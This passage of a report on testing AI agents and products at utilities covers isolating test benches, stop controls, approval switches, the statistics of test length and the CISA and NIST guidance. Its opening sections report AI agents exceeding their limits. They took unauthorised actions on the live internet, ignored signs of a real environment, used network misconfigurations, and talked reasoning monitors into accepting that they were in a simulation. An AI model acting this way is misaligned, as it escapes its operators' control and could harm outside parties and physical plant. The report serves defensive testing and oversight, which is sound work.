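Under either explanation, a test site can't rely on instructions alone to contain an AI agent. Better models lower the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Not every incident results from a wrong setting. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions during training or testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half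 reached an outside party. None of the outside systems named in these accounts controlled physical equipment, but a test bench at a waterworks could be connected to systems that control pumps.

### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use it for AI, as ExecutiveGov explains.

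The practices concern what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. One of their examples is moving physical equipment without authorisation, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection because these count as instructed. A plant should include them too, since a pump that starts at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever the cause.

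NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of the measures they recommend in response. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs and route its traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. They should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them, but use AI for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, which rules out a working plant.

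The practices are voluntary and focus on AI developers. According to the TechRadar article, they do little for the outside organisations that agents have broken into. They are still a useful start for a utility or vendor that wants to test an industrial product with agents, but a test bench with motors and valves needs additional practices.

### Proving that the bench is isolated

An engineer should log in with the agent's account on the computer the agent will use and try to reach a harmless outside server that the testers own. The engineer should try every route, including Wi-Fi, any mobile modem inside the equipment and the link to the real plant. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. If an attempt is blocked without an alarm, the barrier works but nobody would notice an agent probing it. The test takes perhaps an hour, and the team should repeat it after every change to the network.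 This check would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests before the models used it.

Cloud-based products are harder to test in isolation because they may not work when disconnected. An agent that uses a commercial model also needs a connection to the model's provider. The gateway can allow only those connections, while the agent's commands run on a separate computer with no outside link. Attacking the vendor's live service could disrupt other customers, so the vendor should supply a separate copy, like the one needed to test a fleet of inverters. The agent's instructions should list the systems it may attack, and any fictional company should have a name that no real company uses.

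The barriers inside the test bench need the same check. A misconfigured router in AISI's network let the models reach protected services directly, when they should have had to break into the outer machines first. Nobody outside was harmed, but the test did not measure the defence the models bypassed.

Monitoring has to rely on records that the agent cannot write, such as network traffic logs, which do not contain the model's arguments. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

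### Spare controllers and a stop that works

After Forescout's agent had adapted the attack, the researchers asked it to extend the result. One of its attempts to do so overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory, and the device never worked again. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack.

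A bench therefore needs spare hardware. If each run has a 5% chance of destroying the controller, a series of 30 runs has a 79% chance of destroying at least one. With four controllers, the testers would have a 94% chance of finishing the series. The 5% is an assumption, and the first few runs will show whether it is too low. The testers should not borrow the plant's emergency spares, because the plant may then have no replacement when a working controller fails. They also need a saved copy of every program and a way to check that a reset has restored it.

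The stop needs two controls, because halting the agent doesn't halt a motor it has already started. One should cut off the agent's access to the bench. The other, wired separately from the network, should cut power to moving equipment or bring it to a safe state. Cutting power isn't always safe, because some equipment, such as a cooling pump, may have to keep running.

Testers can try the stop control during a harmless task. If the agent sends a command every second and a person takes 30 seconds to react, the agent sends 30 more commands before it is stopped. The testers then watch the bench for a while and restart the devices, in case the agent left a scheduled command behind. They should also switch off the monitoring and check that the agent stops, since the October practices call for a shutdown policy that covers monitor failures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and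 Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not be enough if the agent can work through several. Before the agent starts again, someone should check the alarms, logs, gateway and stop control.

### Approval before anything moves

Booz Allen's rule that a person signs off on every physical action is a good one, but a site should not rely on the agent to pause and ask. An agent can ignore that instruction, as Anthropic's models ignored signs that they were on the real internet, or it may fail to recognise that a command will move something. A physical key switch that blocks commands to the motor until a person turns it avoids both problems. The local-control setting that blocked the remote motor start in Booz Allen's lab worked similarly.

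The person who approves the agent's commands should know the equipment and see the exact command, the device it affects and the state of the process. Approving hundreds of requests leads people to accept them by habit, so testers can let the agent act freely on a simulated process and require approval only for commands that would move real equipment. They should log the time spent waiting for approval separately, because a slow approver could otherwise make the product look better defended than it is.

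Someone has to be present throughout. Two people supervising a 15.4-hour run at an assumed $60 an hour each cost about $1,850, or 11 times the model fees for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A small utility would struggle to pay for that and for the bench, especially for a product it may not buy. It makes more sense for the vendor to pay once and show all its customers the results, or for utilities to share a national test facility. Commercial laboratories are another option. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, for example, offers hardware-in-the-loop testing and a laboratory that mirrors production systems. The utility would still have to compare the laboratory's settings with its own, because a product that resisted attack with every default password changed may arrive at the pumping station with the defaults restored.

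## How long a test must run

Testing a product with its cloud service disconnected takes an afternoon, and attacking it on a test bench may take a few weeks, but a plant can run the same product for ten years. A product may pass every short test and still fail too often to be safe. How much a clean result proves depends mostly on how many trials or hours it covers, and a buyer can calculate this by hand.

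### The rule of three

Suppose a product has the same probability of failing, p, in every trial, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 299 trials will all succeed about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

The general limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to estimate the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

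The 95% means that a product exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20, not that a product that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

To show that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials. A product that sets a chemical dose every five minutes makes that many decisions in under 11 days. Dangerous failures need a much stricter limit, and engineers often count them per hour of operation:

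| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 342 years |

If one failure occurs, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test in the first row takes about 4,700 hours instead of 3,000. An observed failure rate also needs a statement of its uncertainty. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated rate of 0.003. From that estimate alone, a tester cannot determine how confident to be that the true rate is above 0.001.

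Testers should also record every attempt. A product that fails on average once per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-hour test. If the vendor restarts the test after each failure and its repairs don't work, the product has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years to see a failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

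In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that, for someone with no prior knowledge of a product, a product that has run for any number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for the same number again without failing. By their formula, a product that has just passed a 3,000-hour test has about a 3% chance of running for ten years without failing. An engineer who knows the product well can justify more confidence, but the extra confidence comes from that knowledge, not from the test.

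Few plant products need to be as reliable as flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper, rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all systems. They noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are right. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

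### What weakens a clean result

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but consecutive trials at a plant are often not independent. A dosing product makes 288 decisions on a calm day, but the water hardly changes, so they are closer to one trial than to 288. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that software failures often cluster, for example when an aircraft flies through worsening weather, and show that assuming independence can make a reliability claim too optimistic. Testers should therefore count the storms, algae blooms and pump changeovers in a test as well as the hours.

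Trials can also differ from real use. A test on clean river water gives little evidence of how a product will perform when the river floods. A flood that comes on average once in ten years has about a 10% chance of occurring during a one-year test and a 27% chance during a three-year test, so even a long record without failures may not include a flood.

Updates also shorten the test record, because results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool can also invalidate earlier evidence. If a vendor updates its product every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours on one unit. By the rule of three, the strongest claim that unit can support is fewer than one failure per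 243 hours. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program could become.

Attackers look for the conditions that make a product fail, so the failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to their chance of success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a better attack can provide more evidence than a longer test. Suppose an attack method succeeds against 90% of weak products and 10% of sound ones. If it fails against a product, the odds that the product is weak fall by a factor of nine. If a weak product fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a sound one on one in 2,000, Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. These rates are illustrative, but a plant with money for only a skilled attacker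 or a longer list of standard attacks should usually hire the attacker.

### More units, simulated storms and all four seasons

A vendor can run many units in parallel. With 1,000 units, 3 million hours takes 125 days. The units have to run the same version in conditions that vary as much as real use does. A thousand units on one river are all exposed to the same flood, so they provide little more evidence about floods than one unit would.

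A faulty product running on 1,000 real plants could also do a great deal of harm during those 125 days. A staged rollout reduces that risk because the early sites collect failure-free hours before the vendor adds more sites. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for staged rollouts of self-driving cars. The method ties each stage to a cautious estimate, based on driving so far, of how long the cars will run without failure.

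Simulation can supply conditions that rarely occur. Suppose severe storms make up 0.1% of a plant's operating time, or about nine hours a year. A 3,000-hour test would include only about three storm hours. If engineers instead simulate 3,000 storm hours without a failure, they can rule out more than one failure per 1,000 storm hours. Because storms make up a thousandth of operating time, that means less than one storm-related failure per million hours of operation. Engineers would still need separate evidence about failures in ordinary conditions.

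Testing storms more often than they occur works only if engineers know how common they are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows testers to pick some tasks more often than users would, but only if they know the difference in frequency and correct for it. If storms become three times as common as the engineers assumed, the upper limit on the rate of storm failures triples.

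The storms also have to differ. A computer that checks a dose in 0.1 seconds could work through 3 million hours of five-minute decisions in six weeks, but a plant with three years of records has only about 26,000 hours to replay. Replaying them 100 times adds almost no evidence. Engineers can vary the records by changing the flow, delaying a sensor or combining a flood with a pump failure, and they should ask an operator whether the results look realistic. Tests with real controllers run in real time, so 3,000 hours would take 125 days on one hardware-in-the-loop bench.

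A test can run for enough hours and still miss seasonal conditions. A 125-day test that starts at the start of June ends in early October, before any ice or spring snowmelt. Four blocks of about 31 days, one in each season, give the same number of hours but take about ten months.

Evidence from one season has some value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, with an assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, 1,000 failure-free winter trips through a traffic situation could replace only about 120 summer ones. For a plant moving from summer to winter, it would be harder to justify assuming that the new season is no worse.

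### Shadow mode

Running a dosing product in shadow mode exposes it to real storms and sensor faults without risking a wrong dose, but staff have to review its output. If the product calculates 288 doses a day and 5% of them differ from the plant's own dose by more than a set amount, staff have about 14 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 2.4 hours a day, or about 300 hours over a 125-day test. Staff should also review a random sample of the cases where the product and the plant agreed, because both doses can be wrong.

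The main weakness of shadow mode is that it does not show what would have happened if the plant had used the product's dose. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a safety monitor that brakes a self-driving car. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the simulation. For a dosing product, engineers can enter its dose into a model of the plant and calculate the resulting chlorine level.

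Shadow mode can also hide errors that build up. The plant's own controls keep correcting the water, so the product starts from normal conditions every five minutes. A product that always dosed slightly too little might look acceptable in shadow mode and then let the chlorine level fall steadily once it took control. Engineers need to let the product control the dose, first in a hardware-in-the-loop test and then in a short live trial with tight dose limits and an operator present.

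Before the test starts, the plant should write down what counts as a wrong dose. Logs should record the product version, each error and its type. Salako and Muhammad found that records that do not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously. For chlorine, staff should record overdoses and underdoses separately.

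AI agents are also hard to test because their mistakes are so varied. A vendor can fix every known mistake and still not know how many others remain. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen. Their upper limit on this chance remains valid however often testers check it, so testers can stop as soon as the limit is low enough.

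Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents. Testers needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure. That standard is far too low for an agent that can operate a pump. Using an AI judge for some of the labelling cut the sessions people had to label from 3,045 to 896 but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. The method also treats all failures as equally serious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from an event too rare to detect if its damage could be unlimited.

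### An independent protective layer

An independent protective layer is a separate device, such as a safety instrumented system, that stops an unsafe action before it causes harm. A fixed limit in a PLC can also serve as one if the AI product cannot change it.

Suppose an AI product takes one unsafe action per 1,000 hours, and the layer fails to stop one in every 1,000 unsafe actions. If the two fail independently, the accident rate is:

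1/1,000 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

Demonstrating a rate of one accident per million hours directly would take 342 years on one unit. With a safety layer, testers have to show only that the AI product takes fewer than one unsafe action per 1,000 hours and that the layer fails less than once in 1,000 demands. To have 95% confidence in both results together, they need about 97.5% confidence in each, which takes about 3,700 hours (154 days) and 3,700 test demands, all without a failure. If each demand takes ten minutes, a test bench can run them all in under four weeks.

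The calculation is wrong if the AI product and the layer can fail for the same reason. For example, if both read the same chlorine sensor and it freezes at a low value, the AI product raises the dose and the layer does not stop it. The table shows how quickly such common-cause failures remove the benefit.

| Share of unsafe AI actions that the layer misses because of a shared fault | Accidents per million hours |
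|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

At 1%, the plant would expect an accident about every ten years instead of every 114.

Testing the two together for a long time will not show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, although joint failures would be about 1,000 times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. At a waterworks, a flood might cause errors in the AI product and also foul the layer's sensor.

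Engineers therefore have to make the layer independent, with its own sensor, preferably of a different type, its own power supply and a simple fixed program that no account on the AI product's network can change. They can then test for shared faults one at a time by freezing the AI product's sensor, cutting each power supply and fouling both sensors. These tests would probably take a few days. The redundant controllers at Google's London data centre would have failed such a review because both ran the same faulty logic.

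The layer's safe state needs testing too. Shutting off the chlorine prevents an overdose but leaves the water untreated, so the layer may also have to stop water from leaving the plant. Staff should check how long the stored water will last.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a related design called runtime assurance. A monitor continuously checks whether the learned model is reliable and, if it isn't, switches to a less capable but more dependable system. The guidebook warns that this creates new ways to fail, so testers have to check that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches in time in both directions, and that the backup system can do the job. If a person takes over, testers must also consider their attention, fatigue and response time. A monitor that uses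 the same sensor readings as the model can still accept a false reading that looks normal, so the plant also needs a protective layer with its own sensor.

### The cost of waiting

In an opinion article in POWER magazine, Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues that operators and suppliers should develop, test and install patches faster and more often. Simonovich writes that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover from it. The article gives no source for the 15 minutes, which is close to the fastest run in Booz Allen's laboratory. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure, because a known flaw stays open during the months its patch spends in testing.

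Suppose an unpatched system has a 0.1% chance of suffering a successful attack each day. A 30-day patch test then carries a 3% risk of attack, and a three-day test carries 0.3%. Suppose also that one patch in 100 has a serious fault, and that three days of testing find 80% of those faults. Stopping after three days leaves a 0.2% risk of installing a faulty patch but avoids a 2.7% risk of attack. The short test is better unless a faulty patch would do more than 13 times as much damage as an attack.

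If several network barriers cut the daily risk of attack to 0.001%, the longer test avoids more risk than it adds. Firewalls and network segmentation, which Simonovich recommends for software that no longer receives patches, can therefore also give a plant more time to test.

Buyers can avoid part of the conflict by requiring vendors to deliver security patches separately from changes to the learned model. After a patch, engineers can replay three years of recorded readings through the old and new versions and compare every dose. At 0.1 seconds a dose, this takes about nine hours. If all the doses match, they have good reason to keep the evidence about the model's doses. This doesn't work as well for language models, whose answers to the same input can vary.

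Delaying a good product also does harm. If a plant's present controls produce an unsafe dose every 2,000 hours and a new product would do so every 10,000 hours, a year's delay means three or four more unsafe doses at each plant. Nobody knows the new product's rate in advance, but the plant can measure its present rate and use it as the standard. Showing that the product is no worse than the present controls then takes 6,000 hours without a failure, or about eight months, instead of 342 years. That standard is suitable only if the present rate is tolerable. Operators can use the product's advice during the test, but doses they change because of it no longer provide an independent comparison.

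### Setting the length by consequence and reversibility

A plant could combine these arguments by setting the length of a test according to how bad a mistake would be and how often staff or equipment could reverse it in time. This is a synthesis of the arguments above, and none of the researchers cited here proposed it as a rule. If r is the highest tolerable rate of harm and u is the share of wrong outputs that nothing reverses before they cause harm, then:

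failure-free hours needed = 3 × u / r

The values in the table are illustrations, and each plant would have to choose its own.

| Use of the product | Tolerable rate of harm | Wrong outputs not reversed in time | Failure-free hours | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests maintenance jobs | One per 1,000 hours | 10% | 300 | 13 days |
| Adjusts pump schedules | One per 10,000 hours | 10% | 3,000 | 125 days |
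| Sets chlorine dose, with independent layer | One per million hours | 0.1% | 3,000 | 125 days |
| Sets chlorine dose, with operator watching | One per million hours | 10% | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Sets chlorine dose, with no check | One per million hours | 100% | 3 million | 342 years |

The plant has to measure u before relying on it. It should measure u for the layer with the test demands described above, and for an operator with an exercise that includes planted errors, like the one for testing human approval. If the plant has not measured u, it should assume it is 100%. The formula treats u as known exactly, so a plant that has only an estimate should test for longer.

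For products affected by the weather, the test hours should cover all four seasons, even if the formula requires only a few hours. Testers also need to simulate rare conditions. For a security patch, the plant could rely on a test of a few days and a staged rollout if staff have shown that they can restore the old version quickly, because an attack that uses the unpatched flaw may be much harder to undo than a bad patch.

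If the required test would take decades, the plant should reduce the product's authority or add an independent layer of protection. It could start by letting the product only give advice, then let it make small changes, and widen the limits as the same version accumulates operating hours. The plant should not let the product take actions that can't be reversed in time, such as opening a breaker that supplies a hospital without backup power, unless an independent layer can block them.

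## The 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. It sets out an order in which to run tests, but its section on testing contains no durations, sample sizes or pass marks, so a plant cannot use that section to check its own test lengths.

### Who issued it and what it asks for

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote the guidance, joined by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The 25-page document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

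The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff. They should ask whether a plant needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. They should set up governance, which includes testing and clear responsibilities. They should keep people involved in oversight and make sure the plant can still operate safely when the AI product fails.

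The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary, although operators in some sectors are also subject to binding laws.

### The order of the tests

The agencies advise operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing. They accept that early tests can be crude, because crude tests are quick to repeat. As the product matures, operators should move to more realistic systems that still don't run the plant, including hardware-in-the-loop setups. Software copies of controllers can speed up this work when the physical effects don't matter. The product should go into the working plant only after "sufficient" testing on these systems, and should be tested further once there.

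The order makes sense because each stage finds faults that the previous one cannot. If a chlorine model confuses milligrams with micrograms, an afternoon of replayed data will show it. Bench testing will reveal a slow response to a real controller, but a sensor that fouls every August will show up only in the plant. The sequence also treats installation as another stage of testing, whereas conventional acceptance ends with commissioning.

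The agencies do not define "sufficient", so a plant could test for three days or six months and still follow the sequence. They suggest that operators without test infrastructure ask vendors how they test and whether those tests cover the relevant operating systems and protocols. Comparing the vendor's list of versions with the plant's own takes about an hour.

### Limits on what the product may do

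The agencies warn that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The guidance does not define a safety decision. A model might summarise 200 overnight alarms for the morning shift and omit one about a stuck valve. The model has not made a decision, but the operator may never see the alarm. Testers can plant ten serious alarms in recorded logs, run each log through the model many times, and count how often the summary omits one. If it ever does, operators need the full list as well.

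The agencies advise operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. Staff should also be able to check the product's output by other means, including their own senses. Engineers can test this by making the product recommend something wrong on a simulator and timing how long staff take to find the conflicting evidence. Human approval protects the process only if staff can find that evidence before the process becomes unsafe.

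The agencies also want logs to record an AI product under its own identity, separate from the accounts of people and other machines. A tester can check this by picking a changed setting and asking staff to identify who or what changed it.

To protect the plant's network, the agencies prefer designs that push data out to the AI product without giving it standing access back in. A tester can check this by trying to open a connection from the AI side, which should fail. One-way flow suits a product that forecasts maintenance, but a cloud-based product that sets a chlorine dose has to send the dose back to the plant. The plant then has to run the model on site or accept an inbound link and rely on limits in the PLC.

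The agencies tell operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI product. They give no example thresholds. Engineers can gradually degrade the product's output on a test bench and record when the fallback takes over. They should check that control doesn't switch back and forth when the output is near the threshold. Requiring a person to approve the return to AI control prevents this switching. Operators need staff who can still run the fallback, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose their manual skills.

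### What vendors should disclose

The agencies advise operators to write disclosure requirements into their contracts with vendors. The vendor should describe every AI feature, supply a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components) and explain where its models come from and where they run. It should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action, as well as the usual security flaws. The operator should settle whether the vendor may train models on the plant's data, and ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

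The law firm Pillsbury expects that vendors of these products may face greater demands for such disclosures. A town waterworks may be too small to change a large vendor's contract alone, but it can ask for the same clauses as its neighbours.

Buyers can test some of these promises. Engineers can record every outside address that the product contacts in a week and compare the record with the vendor's list. The agencies also want operators to control when AI features are on or off. Engineers can switch off each feature, restart the device, install an update, and check that the feature is still off and the conventional controls still work. This second test takes perhaps a day per product and would catch the kind of unannounced change that Australian operators described.

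### A generator, from first test to daily use

The agencies illustrate the business case for AI with a fictional organisation that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, but they don't apply their test sequence to it. The sequence could be applied, for example, to a utility with 40 generators that each have a serious failure once in five years on average, or about eight failures in a typical year.

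On the first test system, engineers replay three years of sensor readings and repair records. They also run a simple high-vibration alarm on the same records, because the agencies tell operators to consider established technology first. If the vendor trains the model on the first two years, about eight failures remain in the third year to test it on. Even if the product predicts all eight, it could miss up to 31% of future failures, by the method used for test lengths. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments, so the engineers should keep this system off the internet.

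The second stage connects a generator's real controller and data gateway to a simulated generator. This is a good way to test the connections, but it gives little evidence about the accuracy of the predictions, because a simulated bearing wears out the way its programmers expect. The example limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. Engineers should measure bandwidth use in the worst case, such as when a link returns after a day-long outage and 40 generators send their stored readings at once.

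The product should at first only read data in the working plant. The agencies describe monitoring such a maintenance product with a statistical check for unusual predictions, a dashboard for operators, a log of all inputs and outputs, and regular attack tests. Staff keep to their existing maintenance schedule and also inspect a generator whenever the product gives a warning. A workshop should examine any part they replace to find out whether it was about to fail.

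Later, the utility could let the product schedule maintenance earlier but not postpone it, because an unnecessary early service wastes money, while a wrongly postponed one could leave a pumping station without power.

### Which criteria the example leaves out

The only risk the agencies name in the example is replacing equipment too early. They do not mention that the product could give no warning before a generator fails. Elsewhere, but not in the example, they tell operators to understand both false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of real faults. The limits in the right-hand column are illustrations for the 40 generators.

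| What to test | Criterion in the example | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 30 days before a failure | The shortest warning that still counts, such as 28 days |
| Missed failures | None | A limit, such as one in ten |
| False alarms | Rare, with context, and possible to act on | A limit, such as ten a year |
| Network load | No more than 80% of bandwidth | The conditions in which to measure it |
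| Data protection | Protection in transit and in storage; a log of access and changes | An attempt to read and alter the data without permission |
| Benefits | 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, 10% better equipment effectiveness | A baseline and a period long enough to rule out luck |
| Return to the old method | None | The number of misses at which staff go back to the fixed schedule |

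How early a warning must come depends on how long the repair takes. If staff take three days to act on a warning and two days to inspect the generator, and a new part takes 21 days to arrive and two days to fit, the utility needs 28 days' warning. A warning 20 days before the failure comes too late, so testers should count it as a miss unless the utility keeps the part in stock.

To show that the product misses fewer than one failure in ten, the utility would have to see it predict about 30 failures in a row. At eight failures a year, that would take nearly four years. False alarms are quicker to measure. If the product checks every generator once a week and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, staff will make about 21 unnecessary inspections a year.

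The figures for benefits can mislead. With an average of eight failures a year, chance alone would bring six or fewer, a drop of at least 25%, in about three years out of ten, so a useless product could appear to have cut downtime. The target for maintenance costs is riskier still, because the easiest way to meet it is to do less maintenance, and the resulting failures may come years later. These goals are reasonable for a business case, but the utility shouldn't accept the product just because it meets them.

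### Should the guidance have set numbers?

The guidance has three paragraphs on testing. It reasonably sets no single pass mark, since it covers every kind of infrastructure. The agencies note that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors and that each sector has its own safe states. A waterworks can often supply water from its storage tanks for some hours, while protective equipment on a power grid may have to act in a fraction of a second.

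Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for varying the approach. They study AI in machines that act on the physical world, and match four modes of oversight to sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. An SC Media opinion column, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, argues for flexible thresholds tied to outcomes, on the grounds that rigid checklists quickly go out of date.

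Flexible guidance can still contain numbers, and the column already calls for thresholds. The agencies included non-binding figures such as 80% and 25% in the generator example, and they could have done the same for the length of a test. They could also have given a procedure for choosing that length, such as calculating it from the highest tolerable failure rate. The procedure would be the same in a hospital and a power station, even though the numbers would differ. Without such a procedure, a vendor can truthfully claim to have followed the sequence after three days of testing.

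Some contributors had an interest in the result. The agencies thank BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. All the named companies except BP, an energy company, sell network or security products, and a limit on false alarms could apply to the attack detectors that some of them sell. The acknowledgements do not show what each company contributed, so the companies may have had nothing to do with the lack of limits. Their knowledge of plant networks is a good reason to consult them, but it would have been better to name some independent testers too.

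### What researchers say operators need

A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains why good advice and research are often not put into practice at industrial plants. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) examined 226 sources for *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*. They list the joint guidance among frameworks that offer useful principles but limited help with old equipment, continuous operation, vendor-controlled models and strict timing. This criticism is a little harsh, since the agencies do discuss vendors and timing, but the guidance does offer few procedures.

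Researchers usually test AI security offline, on models they can inspect and against attackers with set limits. Operators run their plants continuously, have short windows for testing, can't see inside a vendor's model and tolerate few false alarms. A defence that needs full access to the model, plenty of labelled data or frequent retraining may therefore work well in a study but be unusable at a waterworks. Thapa and colleagues also describe a gap between principles and procedures. A principle such as "human oversight" doesn't specify who may quarantine a model at 3 a.m. or how to switch to the fallback.

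They propose five criteria for judging whether a security technique will be useful in practice. The most helpful for testers is the time from the start of an incident until someone contains it. This includes the time staff take to confirm an alarm and get approval, so a faster detector may barely shorten it. The other criteria are explanations that help an operator decide what to do, resistance to attacks that combine several methods, control over the supply chain, and incident response that covers models and their data. They point out that a list of components or a digital signature can show where a model came from but not that it behaves safely. A buyer who receives the disclosures CISA recommends still has to test the product.

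The review, which the researchers call an interpretive synthesis, does not set pass marks either. They linked 157 sources to new capabilities for attack and defence, but only 23 to failures that spread from one system to another, which are much harder to observe.

In the United Kingdom, the research organisation RAND Europe is working with the AI Security Institute on a related problem. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes planned indicators of how much operators depend on AI, what could make that dependence fragile, and how well they could recover. RAND Europe says there is no widely adopted way to assess this yet.

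### The NIST profile

NIST plans more specific advice for the United States. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in April that NIST would write a profile, a version of its general framework for managing AI risk, for critical infrastructure. They say it will cover rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and measurable steps, and will take account of old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the steps will include test lengths or limits on errors.

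One of their examples would improve on the joint guidance. They describe monitoring systems that detect when the environment moves outside "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which someone has checked that the product works. Suppose the utility tested its generator product at air temperatures up to 35°C. In a 40°C heatwave, the product should mark its forecasts as untested. A tester can check this in an hour or two by feeding in readings from just outside the tested range.

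Sheh and Stanley also list a need for deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This would be hard to reconcile with language models with built-in randomness, unless NIST limits the requirement to the parts of a system that act on equipment.

NIST is also revising its OT security guide. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* that the planned changes include advice on AI, cloud services and digital twins (simulated copies of real equipment).

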